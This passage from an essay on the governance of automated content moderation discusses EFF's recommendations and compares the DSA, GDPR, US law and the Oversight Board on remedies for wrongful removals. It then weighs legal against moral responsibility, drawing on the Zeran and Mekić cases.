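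In July 2026 EFF built on the Principles with eight recommendations for companies and lawmakers. EFF recommended that automation help human moderators, not replace them, and that people decide appeals promptly after hearing the user explain the context. It said companies should disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias (particularly in smaller languages and conflict zones), assess its effect on human rights and hold their vendors to the same standards. It also said lawmakers shouldn't require automated moderation, even indirectly, or dictate technical designs that favour or disfavour particular speech.

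The first recommendation is stricter than the Principles, which allow a sufficiently reliable program to act alone. Read literally, it would require a person to approve the removal of every new copy of a known abuse image, which would expose reviewers to the image again for almost no benefit. It is much more convincing for the disputed posts EFF has in mind, such as war journalism. The warning to lawmakers is justified, because a law that punishes platforms for missed violations but not for wrongful removals gives them a reason to lower their thresholds for removal, and users like Nora would bear the consequences.

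### Reasons, correction, compensation and punishment

Someone whose post or account a platform wrongly removes may want several things, and the regimes differ in which of them they secure.

| | Reasons | Correction | Compensation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | A specific statement for each restriction | A complaint with human supervision, then a non-binding dispute body or a court | For losses caused by a breach of the Act | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
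| GDPR | An explanation of a significant automated decision | Usually a right to human intervention and to contest the decision | For harm caused by a breach of the regulation | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US federal law | No general right | No general right | Mostly blocked by Section 230, except for broken promises and some other claims | Mainly for federal crimes |
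| Oversight Board | Published reasons in the few cases it takes | Binding for the post in question | None | None |
| Santa Clara Principles and EFF | Recommended | Recommended | Not covered | Not covered |

European law is strongest in requiring platforms to explain their decisions and correct their mistakes. It also provides for compensation and fines, but only when the regulations are broken, and neither regulation sets a maximum error rate. Suppose Nora's platform sends her a clear notice, has a qualified person consider her complaint and reopens her account after a month. The platform may have done everything the DSA requires, but she would still have lost a month's income. She might recover it under Article 22 or her contract, but only if a court agreed.

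### Legal and moral responsibility

Someone can be morally responsible without being legally answerable. Section 230 protected AOL from Zeran's lawsuit, but that didn't make it acceptable to leave up posts that were bringing him death threats. Congress granted the immunity partly because it feared that platforms would otherwise delete too much or stop moderating. That may justify keeping such cases out of court, but it doesn't show that an employee who ignored the complaints did nothing wrong. On Howard's account, a platform that knows about a dangerous post and can easily remove it has a duty to do so in any country.

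The Amsterdam judgment differs less from Kiener's view. It found X legally at fault for its silence, not for linking Mekić, an innocent man, to child abuse. Kiener would say that X also owed him an answer for the mistake itself, even if its filter was reasonable. X could easily have apologised on 16 October 2023, when it already knew it had been wrong.

The law can also hold a company liable when nobody in it deserves much blame. If a software fault stops a platform from sending statements of reasons for a week, the platform breaks the DSA even if its engineers were careful and repaired the fault quickly. Making the company pay can still be fair, since it profits from the system and can bear the loss more easily than its users.

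Individuals are harder to hold legally liable. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, which answers parliament's questions about the Mekić appeal, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), pointed out that the GDPR doesn't rule out personal liability for directors and that a regulator can sometimes fine a manager personally. To do so, the regulator would have to attribute a breach of the GDPR to the manager. A manager who chose a threshold of 0.90 and refused to pay for 780 hours of review might have broken no law, yet would be among the first people Nora could reasonably blame.
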